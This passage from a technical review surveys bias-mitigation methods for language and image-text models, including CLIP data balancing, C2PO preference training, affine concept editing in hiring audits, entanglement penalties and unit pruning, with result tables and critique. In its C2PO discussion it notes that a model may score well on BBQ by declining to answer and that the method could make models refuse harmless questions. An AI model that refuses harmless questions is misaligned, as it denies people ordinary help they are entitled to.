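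The evidence on general-purpose models is less encouraging. Görge and colleagues removed stereotyped passages from a text collection, balanced the representation of groups by gender, religion and age, and fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the corrected text. The text became less biased by their measures, but the models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks. Görge and colleagues also criticise the common practice of comparing a model fine-tuned on corrected text with the original model. Any fine-tuning can change a bias score, so the proper comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the uncorrected text.

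### Balancing image-text data

Image-text models learn from pictures and their captions. The best known, CLIP, has one network for images and another for text, trained to produce similar outputs for a matching picture and caption. Users can then sort pictures by comparing them with any written label, such as "a nurse". *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reviews the literature and reports near-universal agreement that CLIP learns social biases from its training data, which comes from the web.

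In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 image-text models to test how much balancing the data helps. They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general tendency to favour one group, as when a model scores "man" higher than "woman" as a label for pictures that show neither. Association bias links a group to something else, as when a model matches "pilot" with pictures of men more than pictures of women.

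Their method gives each image-caption pair a probability q of staying in the data. Let s be 1 if the pair shows or mentions a given group and 0 if not, let π be the share wanted for that group, and let y be 1 if the pair concerns a given occupation. The probabilities must satisfy

|E[q · (s − π)]| ≤ ε₁ and |E[q · (s − π) · y]| ≤ ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small tolerances. If π is one half, the first condition makes the group appear in about half of the remaining pairs, and the second does the same among pairs about pilots. Together, they make gender and occupation nearly independent, as joint balancing does. The method can handle many overlapping groups and occupations at once, and it removed only about 10% of the pairs.

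Weights on training examples can lose their effect in large networks, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think this matters less for CLIP, because training uses each of its billions of pairs only a few times. Balancing reduced both kinds of bias, but two further choices affected each kind differently.

The first choice was whether to balance proxies as well as occupations. If machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data, a model may still associate pilots with men after occupations are balanced, because cockpits look like machines. A language model generated a list of proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase". Compared with balancing occupations alone, balancing these proxies as well reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

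Timing also mattered, because representation bias depended mainly on the last data the model saw, even if this was only 10% of its training. A short period of fine-tuning on balanced data could correct it. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the data from the start, which someone who downloads a finished model cannot do.

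After the data was balanced, models could still tell men from women about as well as before. They were better on average at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. This seems to be because balancing removes pictures of people. Common classification tests contain few people, but people appear in more than 40% of the pictures in COCO, a standard test of caption matching.

This drawback disappeared in a later comparison that used the newer SigLIP design and filtered out pairs of pictures and captions that did not match. To measure association bias, the researchers showed the model a random picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The gap is the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where this difference was largest.

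| SigLIP model | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest occupation gap, FairFace photographs | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Largest occupation gap, UTKFace photographs | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Largest occupation gap, MIAP photographs | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| ImageNet classification without examples | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Correct caption among the top five, COCO | 86.0% | 87.1% |

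A gap of 29.9 points means the model still chose the same gender about 65% of the time, down from 69% before balancing. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough by itself, as Wang and colleagues had found for labelled photographs.

### Training against biased reasoning

Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, change the training objective. They start from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). C2PO stands for causal-contrastive preference optimisation, and its training examples are triples:

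- x, a question;
- r⁺, sound reasoning that leads to the right answer;
- r⁻, the same reasoning rewritten to rely on a shortcut and reach a wrong answer.

One question from the BBQ benchmark describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. Sound reasoning (r⁺) leads to the conclusion that the text doesn't contain the answer. Biased reasoning (r⁻) could lead to the grandfather, based on the assumption that old people struggle with technology. GPT-4o wrote both kinds. For r⁺ it received the correct answer and an instruction to ignore stereotypes. For r⁻ it received a wrong answer and the shortcut to use, such as "assume doctors are male". This produced 15,388 triples, some about social stereotypes and others about superficial cues such as overlapping words.

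The method scores a piece of reasoning by how probable the model in training finds it:

S(r) = (β / |r|) · Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens),

where |r| is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and β sets the scale. The margin is Δ = S(r⁺) − S(r⁻). A negative margin means that the model finds the biased reasoning more probable. Training minimises

λ · [−log σ(Δ)] + (1 − λ) · max(0, δ − Δ)²,

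where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), δ is a threshold and λ divides the influence between the two terms. The first, or soft, term rewards a larger margin but weakens as the margin grows. The second, or hard, term penalises any margin below the threshold.

The gradient shows how strongly each term pushes the margin Δ up. The soft term contributes λ · σ(−Δ), and the hard term contributes 2(1 − λ)(δ − Δ) when the margin is below the threshold δ. The table uses equal weights (λ = 0.5) and a threshold of 2.

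| Margin Δ | Push from the soft term | Push from the hard term |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0 |

At a margin of 1, the model already ranks the two pieces of reasoning correctly, and the soft term pushes them apart with a strength of only 0.13. The hard term adds 1 to that, so training continues to separate them. Feng and colleagues argue that DPO has only a soft push, so it stops too early and leaves the model sensitive to the shortcut.

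C2PO's soft term is unlikely to fade at the settings Feng and colleagues used. With β = 0.1 and a threshold of 1, the margin reaches the threshold only when the average log-probabilities differ by 10. The tokens of the sound reasoning would then have to be, on average, about 22,000 times as probable as those of the biased reasoning. If they were 2.7 times as probable, the margin would be only 0.1. With λ = 0.7, the soft push at that margin is 0.33, compared with 0.35 at a margin of zero. The argument about fading is stronger against DPO, which adds up the log-probabilities of a whole answer instead of averaging them, so its margin grows much faster.

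The hard term helped in practice. Removing it raised an overall bias score from 6.99 to 8.14, and removing the soft term raised the score to 10.38.

### Results of C2PO

Feng and colleagues compared C2PO with six other training methods on two larger models. The table gives the accuracy of DPO, of the best of the six methods on each test, and of C2PO. UnQover resembles the BBQ questions whose text does not contain the answer. HANS contains pairs of sentences that share words but often differ in meaning. StereoSet tests for stereotypes in how models complete sentences, and WinoBias tests for them in how models interpret pronouns.

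| Test | Source of training triples? | LLaMA-2-13B: DPO / best rival / C2PO | DeepSeek-R1-14B: DPO / best rival / C2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Yes | 50.4% / 88.5% / 97.5% | 91.2% / 97.8% / 99.3% |
| UnQover | Yes | 23.3% / 85.9% / 91.8% | 93.3% / 99.9% / 99.9% |
| HANS | Yes | 57.9% / 86.1% / 95.9% | 51.2% / 99.0% / 99.6% |
| StereoSet | No | 41.8% / 64.0% / 67.2% | 33.4% / 60.1% / 60.1% |
| WinoBias | No | 50.7% / 50.7% / 49.6% | 49.2% / 50.1% / 50.1% |

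C2PO's gains over DPO are large on the three tests that also supplied training triples. Training and test questions did not overlap, but they came from the same collections, so a model could learn the format and the expected kind of answer. On WinoBias, no method did noticeably better than 50%, and C2PO's advantage on StereoSet appears in only one of the two models. On the DeepSeek model, the best alternative was group robust preference optimisation, which applies the idea of group DRO to preference training. It came close to C2PO on BBQ and HANS, but on LLaMA it scored only 51.9% on BBQ.

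High scores on BBQ may also result from models declining to choose an answer. Feng and colleagues used only the questions whose text does not contain the answer, according to an appendix. A model that always declined to choose would score 100% on these and on UnQover, and would show no bias. The other half of BBQ, where the text does contain the answer, is designed to detect such a model. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a model refuse harmless questions.

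Another experiment added C2PO to four other methods on a smaller DeepSeek model. Adding it usually improved on the method alone, and it raised scores on school mathematics in all four cases. Compared with the model before this training, the combined methods raised BBQ accuracy from 56.4% to between 62.5% and 89.1%, but differences in error rates between groups also grew, from a total of 4.8 to between 6.5 and 8.5. Accuracy on StereoSet fell from 60.1% to between 46.7% and 50.5%.

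At least one published figure must also be wrong. One table gives the larger DeepSeek model an accuracy of 98.1% on MultiNLI after C2PO, while another gives 65.9%, although the model's other five scores are the same in both tables.

### Whether a prompted rewrite is a causal intervention

Feng and colleagues describe the biased reasoning as the result of a "soft causal intervention" and write it as P(r | do(Z = active)), where Z is the shortcut. In a structural causal model, the do-notation means setting one variable and letting the others follow their usual rules. Intervening on a model's use of a stereotype would require changing that use inside the model and observing how its answer changed.

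The rewriting prompt instead changes the instructions to GPT-4o, which then writes an imitation of biased reasoning. The model in training may arrive at biased answers in another way. The prompt also fixes the wrong answer in advance, so the answer does not result from the shortcut. The two pieces of reasoning can also differ in tone and wording, and the model may learn from any of these differences.

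The pairs are therefore better understood as targeted examples of good and bad reasoning. They may be useful in that role, but the model also learns from them which answer is correct, and this alone could account for much of the improvement. When Feng and colleagues left out the biased rewrites, the overall bias score rose from 6.99 to 9.82, so the rewrites contribute something. A stricter control would use wrong answers reached by errors unrelated to stereotypes.

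The biased examples also contain explicit assumptions, but language models in hiring audits favoured some candidates without mentioning race or gender. Training a model not to write "doctors are male" may leave such unstated preferences in place. Feng and colleagues concede that biases absent from the written reasoning may remain.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Affine concept editing changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes, so it can affect preferences that are never stated in the model's output. Karvonen and Marks applied it to the four open-weight models in their hiring audit. The method has four steps for each layer and each attribute.

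1. Run the model on short texts that differ in the group they signal, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages m₁ and m₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction, b = (m₁ · u + m₂ · u)/2.
4. While the model reads an application, replace every activation v with v − (v · u − b)u.

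Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the two groups average 3 and 5 along it, so the midpoint is 4. An activation of (5, 5) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along u. Step 4 subtracts 3 times u, which gives (3.2, 2.6) and lies at 4. It also moves every other activation to 4 along u, leaving the components perpendicular to u unchanged. Later layers can then no longer use this direction to distinguish the groups.

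A simpler method sets the value along u to zero, but zero may be far from the values that either group normally has. In early trials, this method left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Using the midpoint between the two groups does less damage.

The edit reduced gaps in interview rates, including the 11-point gap that company details had produced in Mistral Small, to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting and usually below 1 point. The directions came from simple scenarios written by a language model, but they also worked on real résumés and when college was the only clue to race. In settings without a gap, the edit changed the overall interview rate by at most 1.8 points.

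General ability declined slightly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

These results are more relevant to ordinary use than those of Tripathy and Buckmann's steering experiment, which pushed activations much further than a change of name does. Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a point between the groups' normal values, and the gap nearly vanished. This is good evidence that the models had been using information along these directions, although the directions could also encode social class or other things that names suggest.

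The edit removes only what one direction per attribute can capture. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, and their results cover who gets an interview, not whether the model chooses better candidates. An earlier attempt they cite roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt format changed.

### A penalty on entangled directions

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, used similar directions during training. The study appeared at a student workshop of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It trains one linear probe to predict the answer from the model's internal representation and another to predict the shortcut. If w_c and w_s are the lists of weights that the two probes learn, their entanglement is

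|w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖),

the size of the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The method adds a penalty to the training loss that discourages the two directions from aligning.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on three tasks, each with a shortcut that fitted 99% of the training data. None of the shortcuts was a group attribute. In two tasks, the model judged whether a film review was positive. The shortcut in one was that negative reviews were in capitals, and in the other that each review began with a speaker label that matched the answer. In the third task, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut was the number of words they share. The table gives accuracy on test data where the shortcuts no longer help.

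| Shortcut and model | Ordinary training | Entanglement penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals, Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Shared words, Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Shared words, Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |
| Speaker label, Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker label, Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

The penalty made no difference for the speaker label because entanglement was already below 0.01 after ordinary training, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 for capitals. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the answer's, and that measuring entanglement can show in advance whether a correction is worthwhile.

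That conclusion goes further than the results allow. Both models still did 11 to 14 points better when the speaker label was present, so they were relying on it. A classifier can combine evidence from two directions even if they are at right angles. In separate training runs, entanglement was roughly 0.1 for both the speaker label and the shared words, although the penalty helped with only one of them. All four gains in the table are exactly 10.0 points, which would be a remarkable coincidence across two models and two tasks, so the result needs replication.

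Just Train Twice failed for a clearer reason. It depends on the first model's mistakes, and Llama got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong when capitals were the shortcut. Singh's method avoids this problem by using a balanced set of examples with labels for the shortcut. Retraining the last layer on such a set would have been a natural comparison.

### Switching off selected units

More selective methods look for individual units that carry the unwanted information. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues rewrite an image classifier's representation as a longer list of simpler features, find the 1% that correlate most with the shortcut, and set them to zero. They compared this with balancing the data on two tasks. One was Waterbirds, and the other was recognising malignant skin lesions in photographs where coloured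 bandages appeared in half of the benign cases but almost none of the malignant ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 and with 200 labelled images per group.

| Task and network | No correction | Group subsampling | Last-layer retraining | Switching off features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 27.7% / 58.1% | 20.6% / 73.0% | 74.9% / 74.8% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 45.2% / 66.5% | 47.0% / 66.1% | 52.8% / 58.9% |
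| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 59.0% / 76.2% | 78.4% / 83.4% | 83.3% / 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 53.1% / 72.1% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 41.2% / 50.3% |

Switching off features works best when labels are scarce, because it needs labels only to find the shortcut, not to train a classifier. With 200 labelled images per group, subsampling was clearly better on AlexNet, an older and simpler network. Switching off features also worked when the only labelled images were of benign lesions. Balancing would then be impossible, because two of the four groups are missing.

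Stronger edits do more damage to a model's other abilities. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reports a similar method for CLIP with adjustable strength. At 60% strength on the text side, a bias score on photographs of faces fell from 16.7 to 7.1, while a score for recognising ordinary objects fell only from 99.1 to 98.5. At full strength on the image side, the bias score fell from 18.8 to 10.6, but the object score fell from 99.5 to 59.1.

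Switching off units in a language model can also increase bias. *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) ranked units by how much they respond when a prompt names a different group, then set the highest-ranked units to zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing five units reduced a score for religious stereotypes from 5.3% to 3.7%, but removing 40 raised it to 6.7%. The ranking measures the size of each unit's response but not its direction, so it mixes units that strengthen a stereotype with units that restrain it. The model kept about 99.5% of its general ability, which shows that an edit can preserve other skills without making a model fairer.

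### Labels, access and comparisons with balancing

The methods differ in what they require from the people who use them.

| Method | Information about groups or shortcuts | Access to the model's weights | Direct comparison with balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual data augmentation | A list of group terms | Needed for training | Is itself a form of balancing |
| Balancing image-text data | Estimated gender and occupation for every pair | Needed for training | Is itself a form of balancing |
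| C2PO | A named shortcut and a biased answer for each question | Needed for training | Only with a worst-group method |
| Affine concept editing | A small set of texts with group labels | Needed while the model runs | None |
| Entanglement penalty | A balanced set with shortcut labels | Needed for training | Only with Just Train Twice |
| Switching off sparse features | Shortcut labels for some images | Needed while the model runs | Yes, for image classifiers |
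| Fairness Pruning | Pairs of prompts that name different groups | Needed once, to edit the model | None |

Feng and colleagues say that C2PO needs no group annotations. It is true that nobody has to label each person's group, but someone must still recognise the stereotype and describe it to GPT-4o.

Access to the weights is the harder requirement for most employers, because they use commercial models over the internet. Karvonen and Marks could audit GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could edit only the open-weight models. An employer who finds a gap in a closed model's decisions can change the prompt, remove names and other clues from applications, or switch to another model, but only the company that built the model can correct it internally.
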